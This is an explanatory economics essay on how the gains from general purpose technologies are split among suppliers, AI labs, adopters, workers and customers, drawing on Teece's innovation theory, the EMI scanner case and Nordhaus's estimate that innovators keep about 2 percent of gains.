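# Who gains from a general purpose technology, and what this implies for AI

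## What it means for value to accrue to someone

A general purpose technology spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). The gains from such a technology might go to the companies that supply it, the firms that use it, those firms' customers, or the workers at either kind of company.

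The three marks in the definition come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who used them to compare electricity with information technology, restate them as pervasiveness (the technology reaches most sectors), improvement (it gets better over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users) and innovation spawning (it makes new products and processes easier to invent). The third makes it harder to say who gains, because people who do not own the technology do much of the inventing that makes it valuable.

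*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three conditions for a general purpose technology (GPT), and that the inventions it makes possible in other fields may matter more in the long run than its immediate effect on productivity. Nine years earlier, when AI could do far less, Trajtenberg (2017) said only that AI had the potential to become a GPT, in *AI as the next GPT*.

### Value, revenue, profit and share price

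People arguing about who gains from a technology often confuse four quantities. Value created is what the technology's output is worth to its users, minus the value of the resources used to produce it. Revenue is what buyers pay a seller. Profit is revenue minus the seller's costs. Stock market value is what investors will pay today for a claim on a company's future profits.

Value capture is the part of the value created that a given party keeps, as profit, wages or savings. Business schools tend to use the term more narrowly. Mazzeo and McDevitt (2012), for example, divide total surplus between consumers and producers and call only the producers' part value capture. The wider meaning suits a technology whose gains may go largely to people who own no part of the firms that sell it.

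These quantities can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A software company sells a drafting tool to 1,000 small law firms for $10,000 a year each. The tool saves each firm $30,000 of staff time, which is the most any of them would pay. The software company's revenue is $10 million. It pays $4 million to a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, to run the tool. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, is 60 percent, which looks healthy. But it also pays its engineers $5.5 million, which leaves a profit of $0.5 million.

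Part of what the cloud company and the engineers are paid is also a gain to them. Suppose providing the computing costs the cloud company only $2.5 million, and the engineers could have earned $4.5 million in their next-best jobs.

| Party ($ million a year) | Receives | Gives up | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 30.0 (staff time saved) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Software company | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
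| Cloud company | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Engineers | 5.5 | 4.5 (pay elsewhere) | 1.0 |

The tool saved $30 million of staff time. It used $7 million of resources, made up of the cloud company's $2.5 million and $4.5 million of work that the engineers could have done elsewhere. It therefore created $23 million of value, of which the software company keeps 2 percent and the law firms keep 87 percent.

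The law firms' $20 million is consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. The term covers business buyers as well as households. The law firms may not keep all of this surplus. If competition forces them to cut their fees by $15 million, three quarters of it goes to their clients, who never bought the tool.

Rent is income above what it takes to keep a firm or resource in its present use. The engineers' extra $1 million is rent because they would have stayed for $4.5 million. Profit and rent overlap but are not the same. If $1 million of the cloud company's gain is the ordinary return that investors require before they will pay for data centres, only the remaining $0.5 million is rent.

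Now suppose investors expect every law firm in the country to buy the tool, and value the software company at $300 million, or 600 times its yearly profit. That valuation is a forecast, and nobody has yet saved $300 million by using the tool. The company then sells $50 million of new shares and spends the proceeds on chips. The chip maker books $50 million of revenue, much of it perhaps profit, before one more law firm has benefited. That profit is real, but for now it comes from the investors. Whether the chips ever create $50 million of value depends on what the software company does with them.

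Real industries show the same gap between creating value and keeping it. Lieberman et al. (2017) measured the new value that major US airlines and global carmakers created over recent decades and found that shareholders typically received only a small proportion of it. Shareholders' returns often had little to do with how much value a firm had created.

Revenue is a poor guide to value because it reflects the price customers pay, which can differ from what the product is worth to them. *Value Creation Versus Value Capture* (Bowman and Ambrosini, 2000) distinguishes use value, which customers judge for themselves, from exchange value, which is realized only at the point of sale. A Fortune article (2026) on how AI companies charge noted that the electric company bills for each unit, not for the value of what the customer does with it. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a similar point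 about AI models in *Three theses on AI value capture*, writing that "willingness to pay is not the price."

An estimate of the gap already exists for AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for an amount picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. They inferred an average valuation of $124.50 a month from the share who refused each amount. Across 115 million adult users, that gave a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year in March 2026. Worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was about $14 billion in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later survey by the same team, which put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The rise came from new users, since the average valuation had fallen slightly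 since March.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, while nearly half of the people in the survey use the tools for work, so some of what the survey counts as a consumer's gain may belong to an employer. The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody gave anything up. A minority of people who value the tools very highly account for most of the total. The median user would have accepted about $11, and if all 115 million users had that valuation, their surplus would be roughly $16 billion a year, close to the revenue figure. The calculation may also understate the gains of the 12 percent who refused even $500, because it stops at that amount.

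Stock market value raises a different difficulty, because it depends on profits that may come from sources that do not yet exist. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) estimates how much cash OpenAI and Anthropic would need to earn to justify their valuations. It also considers income beyond the fees they charge for tokens, the small units of text by which they meter and bill the use of their models. A company whose model helps to develop a successful drug might earn only the fee for using the model, or it might hold a right to royalties or a stake in the drug. The high valuations of AI companies could therefore reflect a belief that they will one day capture the kind of value that now goes to their customers.

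### The parties, and where they sit in AI

At least seven groups may share the gains from a general purpose technology. Suppliers of inputs sell the parts and materials. Makers build the technology and sell it or charge for its use. Adopters are the firms, public bodies and people who use it in their own work. Workers may earn more if the technology makes their skills scarcer, or may lose their jobs. Owners of scarce resources, such as a patent or a site next to cheap power, can charge more when demand for those resources rises. Final customers gain through lower prices and better products. The state taxes the gains it can reach and pays some of the costs of disruption.

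Trajtenberg named as winners the people in the new sector, those who deploy the technology first, and the patent lawyers and restaurant owners who live off the boom. The losers he described are mostly middle-aged people with less schooling whose skills the technology makes obsolete. The same person can both gain and lose. Someone who loses a job to a machine also buys the cheaper goods it makes, but the savings may be far smaller than the lost wage.

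In AI, the inputs begin with chips. Nvidia and others design them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures many of the most advanced. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are a separate party because AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks memory, processor wafers and advanced packaging as separate constraints on supply. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing capacity, or compute. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use compute to train the most capable models and sell access to them. Application firms build products for particular jobs on top of those models, as Harvey does for legal work. Adopters are the hospitals, banks, law firms and individuals who use the models and applications in their work. End users are the people adopters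 serve and anyone who uses a chatbot at home.

Published lists of the layers differ. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, list compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), leaves out data, starts with energy and ends with applications, where he says economic value is created. Both lists leave out the adopters and end users who may gain most.

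Firms also operate in several layers at once, which makes it hard to tell who captures the value in each. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed American AI firms operated on average in two of the study's five layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. The market values they report are for whole companies, so we cannot tell from Alphabet's share price how much investors expect from its models, its data centres or its advertising. The independent labs are easier to place, although *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls that part of the industry opaque. It notes that several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not own large data centres and buy their computing from cloud companies. A good part of a lab's revenue therefore soon goes to those companies.

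Researchers already disagree about which layer earns the rents. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) places the visible rents in chips, memory and packaging, where demand exceeds supply, and warns that even a strong chip company can be overpriced if investors assume that scarcity will last. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that in the long run competition wears down the return on hardware, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips, while the trained model and its brand earn a lasting markup. It adds that the labs were losing money when the paper was published, so this markup was still only a prospect.

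Where the rent accrues also affects what a state can tax. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a British customer of OpenAI contracts with the company's Irish or American arm, so the payment leaves the country as a deductible expense and ordinary British corporate tax does not reach OpenAI's profit on it. A government in that position can still tax what its own adopters and workers gain.

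### Three popular readings of history

People who argue about where the gains from AI will go usually reach for a precedent, and three readings of the past recur.

One view is that the sellers of tools win. Most prospectors in a gold rush find little, so selling them picks and shovels is the safer business. MoneyWeek's *Picks and shovels* presents this as an investment strategy in which investors buy the companies that supply all the pioneers instead of betting on one. O'Toole (2021), in *When everybody is digging for gold*, found an 1876 magazine story about Walter Powell, a Melbourne storekeeper who grew rich selling shovels to miners, but found no use of the catchphrase before 1977 and no good evidence for the common attribution to Mark Twain.

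The gold rush analogy is ambiguous when applied to AI, because a lab is a prospector when it buys chips from Nvidia and a toolmaker when it sells models to a law firm. Two people can therefore agree that toolmakers win and still disagree about whether to expect the profits at Nvidia or at Anthropic. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) announces a shift to the labs in its subtitle. Garicano and Saa-Requejo take the other side, describing the labs as caught between customers who can switch at once and suppliers who are each monopolists.

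Another reading is that adopters gain after a long delay, as with electricity and computers, which firms bought for years before reorganising to use them well. McKinsey's *Where AI will create value—and where it won’t* takes this view. In a survey it cites, almost nine in ten companies had put AI to use somewhere by the end of 2025, but 94 percent of respondents saw no significant value from it. McKinsey expects the larger gains to go to companies that build new products and business models around AI, and concedes that competition tends to pass simple productivity gains on to customers.

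The third reading is that customers win in the end. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor writing in Colossus in 2025, distinguishes how much value an innovation creates from who captures it, and expects AI to create a great deal of value that goes mostly to consumers. Neumann compares AI to container shipping, which transformed trade while competition between shipping lines held down profits for nearly everyone who invested in the ships.

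These readings conflict less than their advocates suppose, because they can describe different periods in the same technology's history. Toolmakers may profit while everyone is building, adopters may profit once they have learned to use what they bought, and customers may benefit after the adopters' rivals have caught up. A fair test has to measure who gained, how long each phase lasted, and how much money changed hands in it.

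Who gains from AI also matters for politics, safety funding and takeoff speed. If labs keep a large share of the gains, they will have more money to influence governments. In the extreme case, which *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) treats as a tail risk, human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Money for AI safety work comes partly from the labs' own budgets and partly from donors whose wealth is in AI companies, so the amount available depends on what labs and their investors keep. Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, may also depend on how the gains are divided, since labs that keep more can spend more on compute and research for the next model.

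## What theory says decides who keeps the gains

How much of a gain a firm can keep depends largely on what everyone else would lose if that firm walked away. *Value‐based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 1996) calls this loss the firm's added value, and uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than that. The loss is measured for the others as a group. An article in strategy+business explains that the remaining parties can usually create far more together than the sum of what each could create alone.

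Suppose a translation agency spends $100 on staff time for each document and charges clients about $100. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, does the same work with $10 of computing, for a gain of $90. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying a licence fee, uses the same $10 of computing but makes more mistakes, so the agency spends $20 on staff time to check each document. The gain is then $70.

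The technology creates $90 a document whether one lab or two sell a frontier model. A single lab can keep at most $20 of that, because above a price of $30 the agency would use the open-weight model. If a second lab sells an equally good model, neither lab can keep anything, because the agency loses nothing when either one leaves. Each lab can win the other's customers by cutting its price slightly, so the price falls to the $10 cost of computing.

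A party's added value is the most it can earn, and these limits can add up to more than the total gain. If one company makes the only chips that any model can run on, its added value is the whole $90. The agency's added value is also $90 if no other firm has learned to use the model. With the lab's $20, the three limits add up to $200, but there is only $90 to share, so bargaining decides the split.

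### Copying, design and complementary assets

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece's revision of a 1986 paper, is the best-known account of why inventors so often lose a strong position. For example, Royal Crown sold the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Teece argues that the outcome depends on how easy the invention is to copy, whether the industry has settled on a design, and who owns the other things needed to sell it.

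Patents protect new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but competitors can often invent around other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only when a firm can sell a product without revealing the technology behind it, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. Teece contrasts this with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use once it is known. In the translation example, the open-weight model's $70 reflects how much of the frontier lab's advantage others have already matched. If a leak of the lab's methods raised that figure to $85, the most the lab could keep would fall from $20 to $5.

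Early in an industry's life, firms compete by offering very different designs. Once one design becomes dominant, as the Model T did among cars, they compete on price, and large-scale production matters more. An inventor may have committed to the wrong design by then. De Havilland introduced the Comet jet airliner well before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had invested too much in production to change course. When copying is easy, an imitator can modify the original idea, and the modified version may become the standard.

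Complementary assets are the other things needed to profit from an invention, such as factories, sales staff and repair shops. If they are generic, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, the inventor can hire them from many suppliers. Specialised assets are harder to obtain, because someone has to make an investment that will be worthless if the invention fails. If the invention is easy to copy and established firms control a specialised asset that nobody can replace, Teece notes that those firms could conceivably take all the profit.

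Teece's main case is EMI, a British company best known for its records. EMI invented the CT scanner, an X-ray machine that uses a computer to produce images of slices through the body. Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, reports that EMI installed the first one in a London hospital in 1972 and entered the United States the following year. Its share of the American market fell while the market grew about fiftyfold.

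| Year | US scanner sales ($ million) | EMI share (%) | Technicare share (%) | General Electric share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 20 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 1975 | 80 | 71 | 11 | 1 |
| 1976 | 160 | 37 | 46 | 3 |
| 1977 | 360 | 41 | 20 | 17 |

Technicare, a maker of medical imaging equipment, retook the lead in 1978, but General Electric soon overtook it. In 1979 the scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared the Nobel Prize. That year the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn, another British company. General Electric later bought the scanner operation.

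Teece attributes EMI's failure mainly to missing complementary assets. The scanner was more sophisticated than anything hospitals normally bought, so it required a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to see their importance. General Electric already had the largest radiology sales network in the country, while EMI's American sales and service team had five people at the end of 1974. EMI's patents did little to hold competitors back. According to Mitchell, most competitors ignored EMI's patent claims, hoping to settle later or have the claims struck down in court.

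Mitchell's account also shows how unsettled the design was. The first commercial scanner took five minutes per scan, and by 1975 a new type took about five seconds. New competitors introduced each of the three generations that followed EMI's original. EMI answered the early challenges well enough to regain the lead in 1977, but by 1978 its British engineers were refining one generation while its American engineers worked on the next.

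Others explain EMI's trouble differently from Teece. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that EMI spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead, and they see the AI labs in the same trap. Mitchell's figures fit this poorly. EMI spent about $10 million a year on medical research in 1977, when 41 percent of the American market would have been worth roughly $150 million. Mitchell attributes the strain on EMI's finances to its expansion into other kinds of medical imaging and to losing ground in the music business. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* points to poor management. EMI bought the Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain while the medical division went for some time without a full-time head. We can't tell from one case how much of the outcome came from the structure of the industry and how much from such mistakes.

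Two recent papers apply this reasoning to AI and reach different forecasts. *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) predicts that tight control of specialised infrastructure and capabilities will leave the market concentrated. *Up the Stack* (2026) predicts little durable profit from selling models. It expects labs to seek profit closer to the customer by building products, placing their systems inside large companies, and making it costly for customers to leave. Both papers expect lasting profit to come from the assets and capabilities around the model, and they disagree largely about who will own them.

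### Why broad usefulness weakens the inventor

Teece's 1986 paper dealt with single products. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), he turned to technologies with many uses and concluded that their pioneers typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value."

Pilkington's float glass process is the main example. The British glassmaker introduced it in 1959, and by 1974 it had cut production costs by about 75 percent compared with the older plate glass process. Although Pilkington had strong patents, it licensed the process to manufacturers around the world for 6 percent of their revenue, because the whole industry wanted it and a family-owned firm could not build all the factories itself. Most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to people who bought glass.

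Teece gives several reasons to expect the same elsewhere. The more industries a technology suits, the less likely it is that one firm has the factories and expertise to serve them all. An inventor that cannot exploit the technology alone is in a weak bargaining position, because its threat to withhold licences is not credible. Inventors of such technologies also tend to sell to other firms rather than to final customers, which makes it harder to charge each buyer according to its gain. For example, an AI lab that bills for computing would charge a law firm and a translator the same for documents that take equal computing, even if one saves the law firm $500 and the other saves the translator $90.

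The argument rests on selected cases, although the economist William Nordhaus also estimated that innovators across the American economy keep a few percent of the gains. A small fraction of an enormous gain can still make a firm very rich. Teece's paper mentions Intel, which invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than thirty years later. Intel held something computer makers found very hard to replace.

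### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step in a supply chain that everyone needs and few can provide. Baldwin (2014) argues in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* that bottlenecks begin as technical problems. A firm that solves one and can stop others from using the solution can then collect a stream of rents.

In the translation example, the sole chipmaker is the bottleneck. Suppose the agencies have no bargaining power. If one lab sells the frontier model, the chipmaker can be sure of $70 a document, because it could instead supply agencies that run the open-weight model, and it bargains with the lab over the other $20. If two equal labs compete, neither can hold out for a share and the chipmaker can take all $90. Suppliers therefore gain when the firms they sell to, or sell alongside, have to compete. Something similar may explain why AT&T, the telephone company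 whose Bell Labs developed the transistor, licensed it widely and almost for free. AT&T bought large amounts of telephone equipment, so Teece thinks it expected to benefit from competition among the licensees. It was also heavily regulated, which limited its other options.

High profits at a bottleneck encourage others to find a way around it. If a second company sold chips that did the same work for $15 more a document, the first chipmaker's ceiling would drop from $90 to $15. Technical progress can also move a bottleneck. Teece notes that faster mobile networks may raise the profits of companies that supply video, while the network operators pay for the upgrade.

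When a supply chain has two bottlenecks with separate owners, the owners can lower each other's profits. Suppose the gain from using AI is spread evenly across documents, from nothing to $90. A single company that owned both the only chips and the only memory would maximise its profit with a markup of $45 per document, and agencies would use AI for half of them. If separate monopolists sell the chips and the memory, each does best with a markup of $30. The total markup is then $60, agencies use AI for only a third of documents, and the two suppliers together earn about a ninth less than the single owner would. The French economist Cournot described this problem in 1838.

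Teece doubts that it matters much in practice. Intel and Microsoft each dominated their part of the personal computer, and he argues that consumers did not suffer because competition among computer makers drove prices down. But that competition could remove only the computer makers' own markups, and it did not reduce what Intel and Microsoft charged them.

### Two spillovers

The markups that reward a supplier can also slow the technology's spread. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who wrote the standard definition of a general purpose technology, identified two spillovers, meaning benefits that go to someone other than the party who paid for them. One runs between the supplier and the industries that use the technology, and the other among those industries.

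Suppose that agencies translate a million documents a year and that the only frontier lab could spend $2 million to halve its computing cost from $10 to $5 per document. This would save $5 million a year. But if developers of the open-weight model copied most of the improvement and cut their own users' cost from $30 to $26, the lab's cost advantage would grow only from $20 to $21 per document. The lab would gain $1 million a year, so if its lead lasted just one year, it would not make the investment, even though everyone together would be better off if it did.

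Adopters have a similar problem. An agency that redesigns its work makes the model more valuable, but it may expect the lab to raise its price once the agency depends on it. Competitors may also copy the new method. Each side would invest the right amount only if it kept the whole gain from its investment, but the lab and the agency cannot both keep all of a gain that needs investment from both.

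The spillover among industries arises because each one's purchases help to pay for improvements that the others also use. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model does not consider that its spending would help to fund a better model for translators. Teece quotes the economist Elhanan Helpman on this point: "A better GPT benefits them all." If industries could coordinate their expansion, they would adopt sooner, and the supplier would have more reason to improve the technology. One very large buyer can partly substitute for this coordination, as Teece argues the US Defense Department did by buying transistors and microprocessors early and in quantity.

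Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that forecasters expected the four largest cloud companies to make $665 billion of capital investments in 2026. Even that much could be too little, because the prediction of underinvestment compares spending with the benefit to society. But the prediction leaves out rivalry. A lab that pulls slightly ahead of an equal competitor may win that competitor's customers, and this prize can lead both labs to spend more than the improvement is worth. Adopters have less to gain from pulling ahead in this way, so the spillovers are more likely to hold them back.

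### Competition among adopters

Suppose now that labs and chipmakers compete so hard that the agency pays only $10 a document for its computing. To benefit from the model, the agency must also change how it takes orders, checks work and deals with errors. The first agency to do so has costs of $10 a document while its rivals still have costs of $100. It can charge slightly less than $100, win as much work as it can handle, and keep nearly $90 on each document.

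The agency's profit depends on how far its cost is below that of its closest rival. If another agency reorganises halfway and gets its cost down to $40, the price falls to about $40 and the leader keeps $30. Once several agencies reach $10, clients pay about $10 and get the whole gain, and the agencies earn no more than they used to despite their far better technology.

Whether moving first pays off depends on how long the lead lasts. An agency that spends $900,000 on reorganising and translates 10,000 documents a year needs a year of earning an extra $90 profit per document to recover its money. If rivals catch up in six months, it loses half its investment, while its clients gain as much as they would have anyway. Reorganisation that is hard to copy therefore lengthens the adopter's lead and makes the investment worth risking.

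This competition can pass on only the gains that suppliers have not kept. If a single frontier lab charged $30, fully competitive agencies would pass $70 of the gain to their clients and the lab would keep $20. Adopters without close competitors, such as the only hospital in an area, may keep their savings for much longer. Their staff may also bargain for a share.

### Switching costs, network effects and learning from use

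Equal suppliers earn nothing in the example because a customer can leave at no cost. A switching cost is whatever a customer would have to spend or give up to change supplier. Suppose moving to the other lab would cost the agency the equivalent of $15 a document in retraining and testing. Its current lab can then charge up to $25 without losing it, even though the other lab offers an identical model for $10. If both labs foresee this, they should compete for the agency before it commits, with discounts or free installation worth up to the $15 a document they expect to earn later. The agency then gets most of the money in advance. Switching costs are most profitable for a supplier that signs up customers before a serious rival arrives.

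A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The effect can also work through software developers, who write programs for the most popular system, and those programs attract more users. In the early 2000s five companies, led by Nokia, sold 70 to 80 percent of the world's mobile phones, and their factories and marketing seemed to make them safe. Apple then introduced the iPhone and, within a year, a store for other companies' programs. Nokia's complementary assets helped it little once customers wanted a different kind of phone.

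According to Teece, competition between such systems tends to leave one winner when there are large economies of scale in production or in the number of users, using two systems at once is difficult or expensive, and a smaller system would gain little by specialising. If one of these conditions fails, several systems can survive. A system's owner may also have to give up some of its gains to attract outside developers.

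Learning from use raises a product's quality. Google's search engine had more searches to learn from than Microsoft's, so its results improved faster and attracted still more searches. A lab that learned from its customers' work in this way could widen its $20 advantage every year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who also think switching between models is easy, doubt this will happen in most business uses, because the most useful data usually sits on the customer's own computers and contracts often bar labs from training on it. They think programming may be an exception, and describe a model that improves itself as the extreme case.

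### What the example leaves out

The example counts only the $10 of computing as a cost, but the lab must first train the model, which costs far more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. Two equal labs that charge $10 a document never recover that money. Eventually one must merge, find other income or stop training, and if only one lab remains, it can charge up to $30. Fierce price competition can therefore lead to a more concentrated market.

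The labs in the example can also serve every customer. If they are short of chips, two equal labs have no reason to undercut each other, because neither could serve the other's customers. The price can then rise to $30, where the open-weight model becomes just as attractive. If chips to run the open-weight model are scarce too, the price could approach $100. Shortages on this scale are plausible, since Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025.

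A lab has to pay for training before it knows whether its model will lead. If it has a one in four chance of keeping $20 a document, and otherwise keeps nothing, its expected return is $5 a document. A lab that succeeds will look very profitable afterwards, but much of its $20 only makes up for failed attempts, its own or other labs'.

Under long contracts, current payments may reflect past bargaining. A cloud company that reserved chips for several years before a shortage keeps paying the old price, and the chipmaker has to wait for its gain. Long contracts can also keep competitors out. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year agreements with TSMC and with memory makers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that a new entrant could not get similar terms in a reasonable time.

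Finally, a supplier may choose to charge less than it could. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply. They say both companies do this so that more customers will build on their technology, giving them a larger market later. They also say that the rents are flowing to these two companies and to the makers of memory. That can be only partly true while prices stay below what buyers would pay. A sole chipmaker that could charge a markup of $90 a document but charges only $50 leaves the other $40 to whoever receives the chips.

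## How much innovators keep across the whole economy

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators across American business kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

That figure covers only Schumpeterian profit, which is profit from innovation above the normal return investors require. A firm that spends $100 million on research and earns back only that sum plus the normal return has made no Schumpeterian profit, however useful its invention.

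### Nordhaus's model

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90. The innovator can set its price anywhere between those two amounts. If it charges $90.70, it keeps 7 percent of the $10 saving and buyers get the other 93 percent. Nordhaus calls the innovator's share the appropriability ratio and writes it as α (alpha).

The fraction then shrinks, because patents expire, rivals copy the invention or work around it, and better products replace it. Nordhaus assumes a steady rate of decline, λ (lambda). At 20 percent a year, the innovator's 70 cents fall to 57 cents after one year and to 35 cents after three and a half. The saving is permanent, so whatever the innovator loses goes to buyers.

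New savings arrive every year, and the profit from innovation in any one year is what remains of all the earlier ones. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, this profit settles at a constant margin over costs:

margin = α × h / (λ − h)

Faster productivity growth raises the margin because it creates more new savings to share, and faster decay of innovators' share lowers it. Productivity growth, h, also appears in the denominator because firms made the older savings when costs were higher, so those savings are larger relative to today's costs. If innovators keep 7 percent of each saving at first (α), lose 20 percent of their share a year (λ), and productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, the margin is about half a percent. If they kept half of each saving at first, lost only 10 percent of their share a year, and productivity grew by 2 percent a year, the margin would be 12.5 percent, which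 would be easy to see in national profit figures.

### The estimates

Nordhaus looked for that effect in official data on American businesses outside farming. He checked whether profit margins widened when productivity, meaning output beyond what extra labour and capital can explain, grew faster. They did, but only slightly. He estimated α at 6 to 8 percent by comparing single years and at 9 to 10 percent by comparing ten-year averages, and took about 7 percent as the central value.

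On these estimates, innovation accounted for 3.8 percent of corporate profits over the whole period. It added about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly return on capital, which was about 5.9 percent after tax for American corporations outside finance. Nordhaus wrote that American capitalism grinds these profits "into such a fine powder" that they barely show in national data.

Nordhaus estimated α but assumed the 20 percent rate of decay. He tried to estimate both numbers together and got implausible results, including negative rates of decay. Earlier studies of how fast research loses its value clustered around 15 percent a year. Nordhaus expected an innovator's own returns to fade faster than that, because competitors also erode its position.

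The estimate of α depends heavily on the assumed λ. Nordhaus's simplest regression gives an α of about 4 percent if λ is 10 percent, and about 16 percent if λ is 40 percent. The estimated profit margin hardly changes, because a small share that lasts brings in about as much profit as a large share that soon disappears. The data therefore support the overall result better than they support an α of 7 percent or a λ of 20 percent on its own.

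### From the first year to the whole gain

The 7 percent applies only to the first year of an innovation. To find the innovator's share of the whole gain, suppose an innovation saves society $1 in its first year. The saving then grows with the economy, by 3 percent a year, because the same improvement applies to more output. Nordhaus discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, so even with this growth, each year's saving counts for about 7 percent less than the one before. The whole stream is then worth $1 divided by 0.07, or $14.30.

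The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and loses another 20 percent a year, so it is worth 7 cents divided by 0.27, or 26 cents. That is 1.8 percent of $14.30. If r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate, the general formula is:

share of the whole gain = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ)

Leaving growth out gives 2.3 percent. Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 percent lies between the two, and the formula reproduces it exactly if α is 8.3 percent, the average of the eight main estimates. Across all the variations Nordhaus tried, the share ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

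The formula also lets us try other assumptions for AI. Labs may keep much more than 7 percent of the first-year gain, and they may lose that share much faster.

| First-year share (α) | Decay of 10% a year | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 13.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

The decay rates here are continuous, so an innovator whose share decays at 100 percent a year still has 37 percent of its original share after twelve months. A lab that starts with half the gain ends up with 13 percent of the total gain if its share decays at Nordhaus's rate, and about 3 percent, not far from the historical average, if its share decays five times as fast.

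The speed at which an innovator's share decays matters because society benefits for decades, while the innovator may collect for only a few years. Even a lab that kept the entire first-year gain would keep only a quarter of the total at 20 percent decay, and about a fifteenth at 100 percent. At these fast rates, halving the speed of decay helps a lab nearly as much as doubling its first-year share.

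Decay in AI may be faster than any rate in Nordhaus's range. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated that, in a marketplace where buyers can easily switch models, a single model version loses revenue share at a rate of 320 percent a year, while a developer's lead in capability closes at 50 to 70 percent a year. A lab that began with half the gain would end up with about 1 percent of the gain if its position eroded at the rate for a single version, and about 5 percent if it eroded at the rate for a developer's lead.

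The formula describes one innovation at a time. A lab that releases a better model every few months could have large, steady revenue even if it kept only 3 percent of the gain from each one, because each new model brings a new share as the old one shrinks. The formula also assumes that the gain grows no faster than the economy. If the use of AI grows much faster than that for some years, more of the gain will come after the innovator's share has shrunk, and the innovator will keep a smaller share of the total than the table shows.

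### The dot-com calculation

Nordhaus used these estimates to ask whether the technology share prices of the late 1990s made sense. Suppose that computers, software and telecommunications made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy, and that productivity in this sector began to grow by 15 percent a year. The sector would then create about $75 billion of gains in the first year and further gains in each later year. Nordhaus calculated that if entrepreneurs kept 90 percent of the gains and their advantage faded slowly, their companies would be worth an extra $5.8 trillion. Share prices had risen by about that much between 1995 and 2000.

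If entrepreneurs kept 7 percent, the extra value would be about $410 billion. On this reasoning, investors could have been right about the technology and still paid about fourteen times too much, because they expected the companies to keep gains that would go to customers.

The working paper gives the assumed share as 90 percent in the main text, but as half in the next paragraph and a footnote. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses 90 percent. If the other assumptions stay the same, cutting the share from 90 percent to 7 percent would reduce the $5.8 trillion valuation to about $450 billion, and cutting it from half would reduce it to about $810 billion. Starting from 90 percent therefore gives a result closer to the paper's $410 billion, although neither matches it exactly. With either starting share, the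 two valuations differ by trillions of dollars.

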